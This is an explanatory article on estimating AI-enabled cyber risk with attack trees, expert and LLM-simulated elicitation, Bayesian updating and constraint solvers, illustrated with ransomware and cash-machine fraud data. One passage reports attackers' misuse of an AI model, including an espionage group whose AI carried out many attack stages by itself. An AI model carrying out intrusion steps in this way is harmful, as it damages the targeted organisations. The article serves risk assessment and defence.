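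Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part, working only on the small-business ransomware scenario. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates. A language model, prompted to simulate experts, supplied estimates for all nine scenarios.

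They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Some expected AI to bring new groups into the business. Others thought the main barrier was getting accepted by an established ransomware operation, rather than anything technical. One such operation had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. In each of many runs, it picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Using the same expert for the whole run matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too. Mixing experts within a run would average out much of the disagreement between them and make the final range too narrow.

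The simulation can also give a very different average from a multiplication of most likely values. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert's distribution for the number of groups ran from 1 to 61 with a most likely value of 10, the mean would be 17. Lopsided ranges like this are common for quantities with no natural upper limit.

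### What the nine models show

Even small improvements in single steps add up. These are the simulated experts' most likely values for the technical steps they estimated in the small-business scenario, next to the baseline:

| Step | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
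| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the remaining steps at their baseline values, the chance of technical success rises from 6.4% to about 10% with the AI of October 2025 and to about 13% with the stronger AI. The stronger AI therefore roughly doubles the attack's chance of success, even though no step gains more than 17 percentage points. The fall in execution from 61% to 60% makes little sense, since the stronger AI is supposed to be able to do everything the weaker one can.

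The AI of October 2025 raised expected yearly harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the invoice fraud. It lowered expected harm in the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage. The simulated experts argued that these AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. The fall is therefore not evidence that AI protects large firms.

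The largest contributor to the increases varies by scenario. It can be the number of actors, the success rate or the harm, but it is never the number of attempts per actor. Execution, impact and initial access are the tactics that gain the most overall. Murray and colleagues included the two pairs of ransomware and sabotage scenarios to see whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For sabotage, the number of attackers targeting large power companies grew relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large companies rose less.

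The benchmark levels behind these results date from October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved 55% of the Cybench tasks on which Anthropic tested it. The best BountyBench result was Codex's 12.5%, which probably understated what AI could do even then, because the public leaderboard lacked newer models. The AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks showed that AI systems have since become much more capable. Those tests don't give a score on either benchmark, but the last column of the table is probably a better guide to the present than the middle one. An analyst updating the model would also need harder benchmarks, because a benchmark that AI has fully solved can't measure further progress.

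### A shorter chain and a wider network

An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), uses a much coarser model. It describes a gang that breaks into one of the 500 largest listed US companies through targeted phishing. The model has only three steps between the number of attempts and the damage: phishing, malware, and achieving the gang's objectives. The last step combines lateral movement, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. The small-business baseline gives these four tactics values of 65%, 90%, 90% and 85%, which would multiply to about 45% as a single step.

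The pilot covered only the malware step, with a baseline of 25%. In a two-hour workshop, experts looked at five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what to estimate. The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve all of Cybench.

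The probability of one step isn't enough to calculate the probability of the whole attack, but it can be used to estimate part of the uplift. In a chain, if AI changes only one step, the attack's probability rises by the same factor as that step's. An increase from 25% to between 40% and 65% would therefore make the attack 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of the other steps. It is doubtful that AI changes only one step here, because it also helps with phishing.

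*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) breaks phishing down differently. It proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states and arrows show which variables influence others. The example nodes include how credible the message is, how well the AI writes, who the attacker is, how often defences detect phishing, and how fast defenders adapt. Most of these are conditions that make an attack easier or harder, rather than steps an attacker could complete.

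The Berkeley researchers prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, whose structure they consider too rigid for tracking AI systems that keep changing. But the two methods are compatible, because an analyst can turn any attack tree into a Bayesian network. Murray and colleagues did this in their cyber report and added benchmark scores as nodes that influence the steps. The Berkeley approach is more useful when a single condition, such as slow defenders, affects several steps.

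Jackson and colleagues advise breaking a threshold down until the variables "sufficiently" describe all of its elements. Taken literally, this could require many rounds of decomposition, and each node can require many estimates. For example, their node for the AI-driven increase in phishing volume has four possible states and may depend on the availability of AI tools and the quality of phishing detection. If those two variables had three states each, there would be nine combinations. Each combination would need three probabilities, since the fourth is whatever remains of 100%, so this node alone would require 27 estimates.

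The exact wording of a step can matter more than the number of steps. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and others in which largely automated AI phishing got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. AI therefore makes the step "a recipient clicks" 4.5 times as likely. But if the step is "at least one of 20 employees clicks", and each decides independently, AI raises the probability only from 92% to almost 100%, because ordinary phishing would already have worked against most companies of that size.

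### When to stop splitting a step

A step is worth splitting if AI helps with one part of it much more than with another. By this test, Murray and colleagues should perhaps have split lateral movement. Experts in their study pointed out that attackers may spread through a network by exploiting vulnerabilities or by deceiving employees. Even a fairly weak AI could help with deception, whereas only a strong one would help with vulnerabilities, and the experts found it hard to average the two. An OR gate with two leaves would have let the experts give a separate answer for each route, and let the analyst model a defence that blocks only one of them.

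Splitting a step is less useful if its probability has little room to rise. In a chain, making a step certain divides the attack's probability by the step's own probability. This doubles the attack's probability for execution, at 50%, but raises it by only 11% for collection, at 90%. The analyst should still consider steps with high baselines together. Discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration all have baselines of 85% or 90%, yet if AI made all four certain, the attack would become 71% more likely to succeed.

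A step can also be certain to succeed but take a lot of work. AI can't raise the success probability of reconnaissance, which is already 100%, but it could save a gang many hours. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe an approach by Rodriguez and others that treats a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources, and measures how much AI reduces the resources it needs. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they expect a probability-based approach to work for more kinds of risk. In a cyber model, an analyst can use both approaches and split a resource-intensive step even if it never fails, as long as the estimated number of attempts or attackers then accounts for the savings.

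An analyst should also have evidence for the new parts. The 30% chance of payment comes from data on ransom negotiations as a whole. Splitting it into victims who pay to recover their files and those who pay to keep their data private would replace one sourced number with two guesses, unless there were separate figures for the two groups. In a study like that of Murray and colleagues, every expert would also have to make five more estimates for each added leaf.

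Splitting a step can change the result by accident. Suppose an expert gives a step an 80% chance of success, then gives each of its two halves 80% as well because both seem likely to work. The step's probability falls to 64%, though nothing about the attack has changed. To match the original estimate, each half would need about 89%. It therefore helps to ask the expert to estimate the whole step as well as its parts. If the estimate for the whole differs from the product of the parts and the expert can't explain why, the analyst has no good reason to prefer the more detailed version.

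## Filling in missing step probabilities

An analyst who has no probability for a step can still set limits on the risk before collecting more data. Suppose the small-business ransomware scenario has no estimate for execution (running malicious code). In the baseline by Murray and colleagues, the probabilities of the other technical steps multiply to 12.8%. Execution's probability is between 0 and 100%, so an attempt's chance of technical success is between 0 and 12.8%. At 2,000 attempts a year and $815,000 per successful attack, the yearly harm is at most about $208 million.

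In a chain, the lower end of this range is always zero, and the upper end depends on which step is missing. Without a value for collection, which has a baseline of 90%, the upper end would be 7.1%. Without values for both execution and initial access, it would be 21%. When the missing value is under an OR gate, the lower end is still useful. In the data theft example, route A works 30% of the time and removal works 50% of the time. If route B's value is missing, an attacker who can try both routes succeeds between 15% and 50% of the time.

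The range may show that the missing value doesn't matter. If a regulator's limit for this scenario were $250 million a year, the scenario would stay below it whatever the value for execution. If the limit were $50 million, the scenario would stay below it only if execution succeeded less than 24% of the time. Experts who can't give a probability for execution may still be able to say whether it works more than a quarter of the time.

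According to the simulated experts in the cyber report, the AI of October 2025 raises the combined probability of all the steps except execution by a factor of 1.32. If AI doesn't make execution harder, 1.32 is a lower bound on the uplift for the whole attack. There is no useful upper bound without a baseline probability for execution, because AI that raised that probability from 1% to 50% would multiply the attack's probability by another factor of 50.

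All these bounds depend on the other values being correct. If every other technical step is set to the top of its range, the upper bound rises from 12.8% to 47%. To narrow the bounds further, the analyst needs evidence about execution itself. If a success rate is available for a larger part of the attack, the analyst can sometimes work backward to the missing step's probability, as Buldas and colleagues do. Otherwise, the analyst can look for a proxy, which is a measurement of something related to the step.

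### Proxies and what they leave out

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues consider four kinds of evidence about the effect of AI: benchmarks, incident reports, red-teaming (experts trying to get harmful behaviour out of an AI system) and uplift studies (people attempting a task with and without AI). They regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most thorough, but also expensive and quickly out of date. They chose benchmarks because testers can run them cheaply on each new model.

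A benchmark score measures what an AI system can do, but experts still have to guess how much that helps an attacker before they have a step probability. For example, a system that solves 60% of the tasks in a benchmark does not give attackers a 60% chance of getting into a network.

An uplift study comes closer, since it measures people doing something like the step, but its result can still be hard to transfer. Suppose 30% of participants complete a task without AI and 45% with it, and the analyst wants to apply this result to a step with a baseline of 70%. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 105%, which is impossible. Adding 15 percentage points gives 85%. Multiplying the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, by the same factor as in the study gives 82%. The odds method never gives a result above 100%, but the study doesn't show that it is the right method for a different task and different people.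 Some studies also can't be run at all, such as a realistic trial in which state agencies spy on a weapons company with and without AI.

The proxies for the baseline are mostly statistics about defences. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues found no success rate for execution. They based their estimate of 50% partly on a survey in which about half of companies had advanced detection software, and on the shortage of security staff at small firms. Their range of 20% to 90% is appropriately wide, because a company that owns detection software may still fail to stop an attack.

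Some statistics, such as detection rates, can be mistaken for success rates. One security firm reported that its detector for lateral movement had spotted 44% of ransomware attacks. This doesn't mean that lateral movement succeeds 56% of the time, because the firm can count only attacks it knows about, another detector may have caught some of the rest, and spotting an attack doesn't always stop it.

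Incident reports can mislead too, because they rarely cover failures. The team got one of its estimates of yearly attempts per group, 350, by dividing about 35 successes by an assumed success rate of 10%. An analyst who later divided 35 by 350 would get the assumed 10% back and might mistake it for evidence.

### Observed misuse is not a success rate

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic produced the largest public count of AI use by attackers, based on banned accounts. They matched 13,873 actions to ATT&CK and found examples of all 14 tactics. About 69% of the accounts used AI to develop capabilities such as malware and 84% used it for defence evasion, but only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it for lateral movement.

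The 6.5% figure is a share of accounts and can't be used as the step's probability, because the study doesn't record how many of the 54 succeeded in moving through a network. It also doesn't establish that AI gives little uplift for lateral movement. The users of the other 778 accounts may have found AI useless for this step, never got into a network, managed without help, or used another company's model, and each explanation implies a different uplift.

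The sample is also selective, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic detected and that had enough detail for the researchers to match to ATT&CK. Attackers who hid their purpose well are probably underrepresented. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that a rise in the count from one period to the next can come from better detection as well as from more misuse.

Their risk score can't fill the gap either, because it adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. The researchers chose addition so that a case would still get attention if one component was missing or unclear. But in an attack chain, a step that is certain to fail makes the whole attack fail, so the step probabilities have to be multiplied.

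The counts can still help an analyst decide what to investigate. They show that attackers already use AI for a step, so it would be wrong to assume they don't. They can also suggest a missing factor. One espionage group received the maximum score of 100 although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because it had built a system in which the AI carried out many stages of the attack by itself. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so an analyst who estimates uplift tactic by tactic could easily miss the time it saves.

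### What reliability engineers do

Engineers who build fault trees often lack data on the exact component they are modeling. They start with generic data (failure rates for the same type of component, pooled from many sites) and adjust those rates as operating data from their own site accumulates. They usually do this by Bayesian updating, which combines an initial estimate (the prior) with new observations.

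For a probability, the simplest version treats the prior as if it were a number of past trials. Suppose an analyst gives execution a prior of 50% and counts it as four trials, two of them successful. This corresponds to a 5th to 95th percentile range of about 14% to 86%, roughly as wide as the range in the cyber report. If testers then attempt execution in ten realistic exercises and succeed in eight, the new estimate is

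(2 + 8) / (4 + 10) = 71%

If the analyst had counted the prior as 40 trials, the same exercises would have moved the estimate only to 56%. The prior's weight matters most when data are scarce, which is when analysts need a prior. Murray and colleagues describe their probabilities with beta distributions, partly because these are easy to update this way.

The same arithmetic works for attacks, but most of the generic data it needs don't exist. An analyst could borrow the ransomware scenario's 50% for execution in a similar scenario, but it deserves little weight because it is mostly judgement. The analyst can count each outdated observation as less than a full trial, but has to guess how much less.

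Engineers often express uncertainty about a failure rate as an error factor. With an error factor of 3, the 95th percentile is three times the median and the 5th percentile is a third of it. If a pump's median failure probability is 1 in 1,000, the range is 1 in 3,000 to 3 in 1,000. This assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve.

An error factor of 3 around a step probability of 50% would put the 95th percentile at 150%. The analyst can avoid this by applying the factor to the odds. An error factor of 4 around even odds gives a range from 1:4 to 4:1, or 20% to 80%. Ordinary error factors work well for quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attempts per group. A factor of 2.5 around 200 attempts gives a range of 80 to 500, almost the same as the cyber report's 75 to 500.

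If several steps have data from real trials, the analyst can calculate a confidence interval for each and carry the intervals up the tree. *QuADTool* (2024) describes a program that does this with little more computing than an ordinary bottom-up calculation. The intervals are wide when trials are few. Eight successes in ten trials give an interval of about 44% to 97%, and estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials. Confidence in the whole set of intervals also falls as the number of steps grows. If each of nine intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all nine do may be as low as 55%.

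### Asking experts, real or simulated

When no proxies or trials are available, analysts use elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining estimates from experts. It is slow and expensive. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity.

Reviewing values that the analyst has already proposed takes less of an expert's time than estimating them from scratch, but the reviewer may accept them too easily. To test this, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to one of their reviewers. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and noticing a wrong value is easier than supplying the right one.

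Experts can also misjudge how much they know. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. The team could not check who was right because the true values are unknown.

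As a substitute, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. The model first worked out what each benchmark task requires, then estimated the step and gave a range. On the small-business ransomware scenario, the only one with human estimates, its probabilities differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower than the humans'.

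The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems, because both the humans and the model saw the baseline values, and a step with a baseline of 70% or 80% has little room to rise. An estimator that added a few points to every baseline might also have come close. Small errors can also compound across steps. If the model were 6% too low on each of the five technical steps it estimated, the attack's probability would be 27% too low.

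Errors in the quantities distort the risk estimate much more. A value that is 70% too low cuts the estimated yearly risk to 30% of what it should be, and two such values cut it to 9%. For the scenario as a whole, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, perhaps because the five personas were too similar, so their agreement is a poor measure of how certain an estimate is.

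The team's other tests support the method. Its estimates moved in the right direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the strength of the defences, and estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These results show that the method is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong. Simulated experts could reasonably fill in the probabilities in a first draft, leaving human experts to work on the quantities and on the steps that affect the result most.

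### Steps that already succeed 85% of the time

To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask them how AI would affect any step with a baseline probability of 85% or more. The rule is sensible for a single step, because its probability could rise by at most 15 percentage points.

In the ransomware chain, however, it excludes discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration, so it could miss a combined uplift of up to 1.7 times. If the strongest AI the team considered also made these four steps certain to succeed, the attack's chance of technical success would be about 23% instead of 13%.

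AI is unlikely to make all four steps certain to succeed. If it only halved their failure rates, the attack would become 1.32 times as likely to succeed. This is more than the combined effect of lateral movement and impact, two steps for which the team did collect estimates (1.15 times, according to the simulated experts).

The rule would be safer if it applied to the product of the excluded steps' probabilities instead of to each step separately. The analyst could then leave out one of the four steps, but not two, because even the two steps at 90% multiply to 81%. Another option is to ask experts for a single estimate of how likely the gang is to get through all four. With five levels of AI capability, this adds five estimates per expert instead of 20, though the experts have to keep more in mind at once.

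A high baseline also depends on today's defences. Exfiltration succeeds 85% of the time in the model because few small firms monitor the data leaving their networks. If more did, the baseline would fall, and AI that helps attackers avoid monitoring would matter more.

### Carrying uncertain values up the tree

Every step now has a value, but many of the values are ranges. Using the low end of every range gives the baseline chain a probability of 0.1%, and using the high ends gives 43%. Both extremes are implausible. If the errors in the nine uncertain steps were independent, the chance of all nine being at or below their 5th percentiles would be about one in 500 billion.

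Simulation gives a narrower, more useful interval than multiplying the ends of the steps' ranges, because a low value for one step is usually combined with a middling or high value for another. With the AI of October 2025, the simulated chance of a successful attack ranged from 0.4% (5th percentile) to 15% (95th percentile). Multiplying the ends of the ranges for the technical steps in the same simulation gives 0.03% to 51%, or 0.004% to 32% if the victim's payment is included.

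Error factors show why. Suppose each of the four quantities in the formula for yearly risk has an error factor of 3. Multiplying the extremes gives a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 in each direction. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the factor for the product is only 9, because uncertainties on a logarithmic scale combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

ln F = √(4 × (ln 3)²) = 2 × ln 3, so F = 9

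The narrower interval is justified only if the errors are independent. If an analyst overrates the victims' defences at all nine steps, the errors won't cancel out.

Simulation also needs a distribution for every step, which experts who speak only of "likely" or "about three days" haven't supplied. Fuzzy attack trees are meant for such cases. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, give each possible value of a leaf a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. In an example of theirs, read here as days, one step takes 2 days (degree 0.4) or 3 days (degree 1), and the next takes 5 days (degree 1) or 6 days (degree 0.6). A combination gets the lower of its two degrees:

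| First step | Second step | Total | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 5 days | 7 days | 0.4 |
| 2 days | 6 days | 8 days | 0.4 |
| 3 days | 5 days | 8 days | 1 |
| 3 days | 6 days | 9 days | 0.6 |

If several combinations lead to the same total, that total takes the highest of their degrees, so 8 days gets a degree of 1. For probabilities, the analyst multiplies the values instead of adding them but handles the degrees as before.

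An uncertain leaf must have the same value throughout the calculation. Dang and colleagues show this with a bank robbery in which opening the vault takes either 50 or 60 minutes. Robbers can enter the bank immediately by one route or in 5 minutes by another, so the fastest robbery takes 50 or 60 minutes. Calculating each route separately and then comparing them also produces 55 minutes, which would require the same vault to take 60 minutes on the first route and 50 on the second. Working up from the leaves avoids this error, provided no leaf appears twice in the tree.

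The degrees are not probabilities, and in the example they add up to 2. They also don't shrink when a result requires many unlikely values at once. If the lowest value of every step in the ransomware chain had a degree of 0.1, the extreme result of 0.1% would also have a degree of 0.1, even though it requires nine such values together. A fuzzy tree therefore produces the widest range again. When experts can give numerical ranges, simulation is the better choice.

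Subjective attack trees keep a lack of evidence separate from evidence of failure. In the version by Al-Hadhrami, Collinson and Oren, in *Security Analysis Using Subjective Attack Trees*, the analyst's opinion about a step replaces a plain probability. An opinion divides 100% between belief that the step succeeds, disbelief, and uncertainty, and comes with a base rate, the probability to assume in the absence of evidence. The expected probability is

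belief + base rate × uncertainty

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), a prior weight determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. With a weight of 2, eight successes and two failures give a belief of 8/12, a disbelief of 2/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. If the base rate is 50%, the expected probability is 75%, and the ransomware chain has a 9.6% chance of technical success.

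With no evidence about execution, uncertainty is 100% and the result depends entirely on the base rate. A base rate of 50% gives 6.4% for the chain, and a base rate of 20% gives 2.6%. After the ten trials, the same base rates give 9.6% and 8.9%, so the choice makes little difference. A simulation that treats every value for execution from 0 to 100% as equally likely has the same weakness. Its average of 6.4% looks like a finding, even though there is no evidence about execution. A subjective tree at least shows the 100% uncertainty beside the result.

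### Attacks that have never happened

An analyst may have no data on any step of a new type of attack and no baseline risk to multiply, and must then estimate the AI-enabled risk directly, in attacks or dollars per year.

Establishing which part of an attack is new helps an analyst fill in missing probabilities. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The actors are new to such targets, but state agencies have attacked industrial control systems before. An analyst could take the step values from the team's scenarios about sabotage at power companies and lower them for less skilled attackers. Tests on cyber ranges could then show how much of the skill gap AI closes. The number of amateurs who would try remains a guess, because neither the scenarios nor the tests provide information about motives.

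A lack of past attacks limits the estimate only if somebody had the opportunity to attack. When every known attempt has failed, a rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of attempts to get an upper limit on the success rate with 95% confidence, so after 100 failures the rate was probably below 3%. If nobody ever tried, there is no evidence about the success rate. For frequency, the same rule divides 3 by the number of years, so 20 years without an attack suggest a rate below 0.15 a year. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons sets an upper bound of this kind. But such a bound applies only to the conditions of the period it is based on, so it no longer holds once an AI system makes the attack much easier.

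Partial attacks are more informative. Nuclear engineers learn about accidents that have not occurred by studying near misses, in which some safeguards failed and others held. Similarly, criminals who got into a power company's network and left without damaging anything provide evidence about the early steps of sabotage. They provide less evidence about the later steps, since they may not have wanted to cause damage.

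If the number of attempts is still unknown, the analyst can give the risk per attempt and calculate how many attempts would make the total risk serious. Suppose a new attack has a 2% chance of success and would cause $500 million in damage. Each attempt then adds $10 million to the expected harm, so ten attempts a year would bring expected harm to $100 million a year. A government may be able to judge whether ten attempts a year are plausible, even if it can't name the most likely number.

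These methods don't work for attacks that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues argued in 2025 that new types of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That period is now over, and AI systems have become much more capable, so the argument needs new support. Analysts who use Bayesian networks can add a leak term, the probability that the attacker succeeds by a route missing from the model. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity. Adding an independent leak of 2% to the ransomware chain raises the chance of technical success from 6.4% to 8.3%, and a leak of 5% raises it to 11%.

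## Using data about intermediate steps and whole attacks

Data on how often whole attacks succeed may make it possible to estimate a step that nobody has measured on its own. Suppose the small-business ransomware scenario has no value for execution, and the probabilities of the other technical steps multiply to 12.8%, as in the baseline by Murray and colleagues. If investigators found that 5% of attempts succeed, execution would have to succeed 5 / 12.8 = 39% of the time. If they found that 15% succeed, at least one of the figures would be wrong, because the chain would succeed only 12.8% of the time even if execution never failed.

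An analyst can also work backward through an OR gate. In the data theft example, suppose that 22% of attempts succeed, removal works half the time and route A works 30% of the time. Attackers therefore get into the network in 44% of attempts. Both routes fail in the other 56%, and route A fails in 70%, so route B fails 0.56 / 0.7 = 80% of the time and succeeds 20%.

This is easy when only one value is missing. When several are missing and the known values are at different levels of the tree, it is simpler to write everything as equations and solve them with a program.

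### Solving for every node at once

Buldas and colleagues proposed this method in 2018. They write each gate as an equation relating a node to its children, and each known value, at any level of the tree, as another equation. The analyst can add limits, such as a less than 1% chance that a thief hacks the bank account, and rankings, such as one kind of fraud being more common than another. The bottom-up calculation cannot use either. A program called a constraint solver then looks for node values that satisfy all the conditions together.

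The gate equations are hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy, because breaking one would contradict the tree. Data and expert statements are soft constraints, which the analyst may relax if they conflict.

A problem is determined if exactly one set of values satisfies all the constraints, undetermined if several do, and inconsistent if none does. The small bank-account tree illustrates all three, with the theft taking as long as the quicker of its two routes, the cash machine and hacking:

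| Known values | What follows | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Many combinations are possible | Undetermined |
| Hacking takes 3 days, cash machine 7 | The theft takes 3 days | Determined |
| The theft takes 5 days, cash machine 7 | Hacking takes 5 days | Determined |
| The theft takes 5 days, hacking 3 | No combination is possible | Inconsistent |

The second row is the ordinary bottom-up calculation, which always gives a determined problem if every leaf has one value and appears once. The third row works backward from the root, but two known values don't always determine the missing one. If the theft and the cash machine both take five days, hacking could take five days or any longer time.

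As a rough test for probabilities, the analyst needs as many known values as the tree has leaves, because each gate supplies one equation. A success rate for the whole ransomware attack can therefore replace one missing step value but not two. If initial access and execution are both missing, a whole-attack success rate of 6.4% means only that their probabilities multiply to 30%, so each could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

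Ranking the steps by how likely they are to succeed can narrow the estimates, even when experts give no numbers. If experts are confident that execution is no more likely to succeed than initial access, the probability of success must be between 30% and 55% for execution and between 55% and 100% for initial access.

### Fraud at cash machines

Buldas and colleagues tried the method on a tree of fraud at cash machines, which has 20 nodes, 12 of them leaves. Its upper part looks like this:

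- Commit fraud at a cash machine (AND)
  - Get access to the machine
  - Execute the attack (OR)
    - Reverse a transaction
    - Trap cash
    - Get the customer's credentials (AND)
      - Get the PIN
      - Get the card

The "get the card" step has several branches, including card skimming (copying the card) and physically taking the card, for example by card trapping or theft.

The researchers took values for five nodes from an industry crime report and applied them to Lisbon, with 300 machines. They warned that the figures were illustrative and might not be accurate. They entered yearly probabilities per machine of 0.46% for fraud as a whole, 1.72% for card skimming, 1.50% for cash trapping, 0.94% for card trapping and 0.38% for transaction reversal. By the counting test, the problem needs seven more values.

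They solved it in three ways. Z3, a solver made by Microsoft, first used only the gates and the records. The researchers then added rankings based on the crime report and a central bank report, for instance that skimming is more common than taking the card physically. One of these statements, that cash trapping and card trapping are equally common, contradicted the records, so their program dropped the record for cash trapping. For the last solution, another program kept every statement but shifted some values slightly to get the closest fit. These are some of the results:

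| Node | Records only | Records and rankings | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get access to the machine | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Execute the attack | 67% | 49% | 25% |
| Get the PIN | 88% | 94% | 58% |
| Clone the card | 3.4% | 3.4% | 18% |
| Steal the card | 50% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The chance of executing the attack falls from 67% to 25%, but neither number is a useful estimate. When only the records are used, six of the leaves have a value of exactly 50%, presumably because the solver started at that value and no constraint changed it. These arbitrary values then affect other nodes. For example, the 3.4% for cloning a card is the 1.72% for skimming divided by the arbitrary 50% for installing a skimmer, not a measurement.

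The two programs also handle OR gates differently. The one using Z3 multiplies the chances of failure, so three ways of getting the PIN, each with a 50% chance of success, combine to 88%. The other adds the probabilities of success. Some of the difference between the columns therefore comes from how the programs calculate OR gates, not from the evidence.

### Reporting the feasible range

A better output is the feasible range, the lowest and highest values a node can take while all accepted constraints hold. To find it, the analyst runs the solver twice per node, once to minimize the node's value and once to maximize it. For the cash-machine tree, this means 40 runs instead of one. These problems can become very slow to solve as they grow, but Buldas and colleagues report that trees drawn by hand rarely have more than 100 nodes.

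With Z3's OR rule, the constraints behind the first two solutions give these ranges:

| Node | Records only | Records and rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Get access to the machine | 0.5–25% | 0.5–20% |
| Execute the attack | 1.9–100% | 2.2–100% |
| Get the PIN | 0–100% | 5–100% |
| Steal the card | 0–100% | 0–0.8% |

The rankings add almost no information about executing the attack, but they narrow the range for stealing the card from 0–100% to 0–0.8%. The solver's value of 0.8% for this step is the top of that range, and zero would satisfy the constraints equally well. Buldas and colleagues present the 0.8% as evidence that the method can estimate a step without direct data, but the rankings only set an upper limit.

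The researchers justify using a single solution by arguing that any consistent set of values is better than none, because it lets the analyst start asking what would happen if something changed. That is true if the answer is roughly the same throughout the feasible range. If it isn't, an analyst with only one solution won't see how much the answer varies. The researchers list the size of the solution space as a topic for future work on accuracy.

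For some decisions, one end of the range is enough. *Usage of Statistical Data in Rational Attack Feasibility Analysis* (Dedegkajev, 2017), a thesis supervised by one of the same researchers, argues that a defender should calculate the lowest feasible cost of an attack. If even the cheapest attack costs more than the attacker can gain, the system is safe from attackers who want a profit. In one of the thesis's examples, an attack has two necessary parts. The first costs between €300 and €400, the second at least €200, and the whole between €500 and €1,000. No upper limit was given for the second part, but the other figures imply that it costs at most €700.

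If success is worth €450 to the attacker, the attack can't be profitable. If it is worth €700, the solver finds a combination that leaves a profit, and Dedegkajev counts the attack as feasible. Strictly, the data only leave open the possibility of a profit, since a cost of €900 would satisfy the same constraints. This is still the right test for a defender who wants a guarantee. For probabilities, the cautious figure is the highest feasible value, not the lowest as it is for costs.

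Dedegkajev also found that the solved values depend on how the analyst draws the tree, even when two drawings describe the same attacks. Feasible ranges avoid this problem as long as the gate rules give both drawings the same results, because a range covers every solution, not just the first one the solver finds.

A feasible range does not show which values are likely. An analyst who already has a distribution for each step can run a simulation and keep only the runs whose result for the whole attack is close to the recorded one. These runs show which step values are plausible given the record, but they also depend on the original distributions.

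### What the cash-machine records count

A solver can't tell whether a constraint is correct. The crime report lists 83 cases of cash-machine fraud in Lisbon over six years. With 300 machines, that is

83 / (300 × 6) = 0.0461

or 4.6% per machine per year. The preprint by Buldas and colleagues gives this figure in the text, but its table of data and its list of constraints have 0.0046, ten times less. It looks like a misplaced decimal point. The slip is in the 2018 preprint, and Buldas and colleagues may have corrected it in the journal version of 2020.

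The solver finds a solution with either number. If the other branches keep their records-only values, correcting the root raises the estimated chance of getting access to the machine from 0.7% to 6.9%. This violates no constraint, because there are no data on access. The solver can offset an error anywhere else in the equation by adjusting the value of a node without data, so a solution is weak evidence that the inputs are right.

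The other four records have a different problem. They appear to be counts of completed frauds, sorted by type. They add up to 0.0454, almost the same as the correct figure for fraud as a whole, and convert back to about 31 cases of skimming, 27 of cash trapping, 17 of card trapping and 7 of transaction reversal, or 82 of the 83.

Gadyatskaya and Mauw's *Attack-tree series*, which also uses this crime report, supports this reading. It estimates the probability of an attack as the number of attacks divided by the number of machines, and multiplies that by the average loss to get the risk. For 2013, its risks for the four types are 115.50, 13.33, 11.67 and 1.08, which add up to 141.58, the figure it gives for fraud as a whole.

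In the tree, however, card skimming is only one step. The criminals still need the PIN and access to the machine, so the gates multiply the 1.72% by further probabilities. This counts those steps twice, because a completed fraud already includes them.

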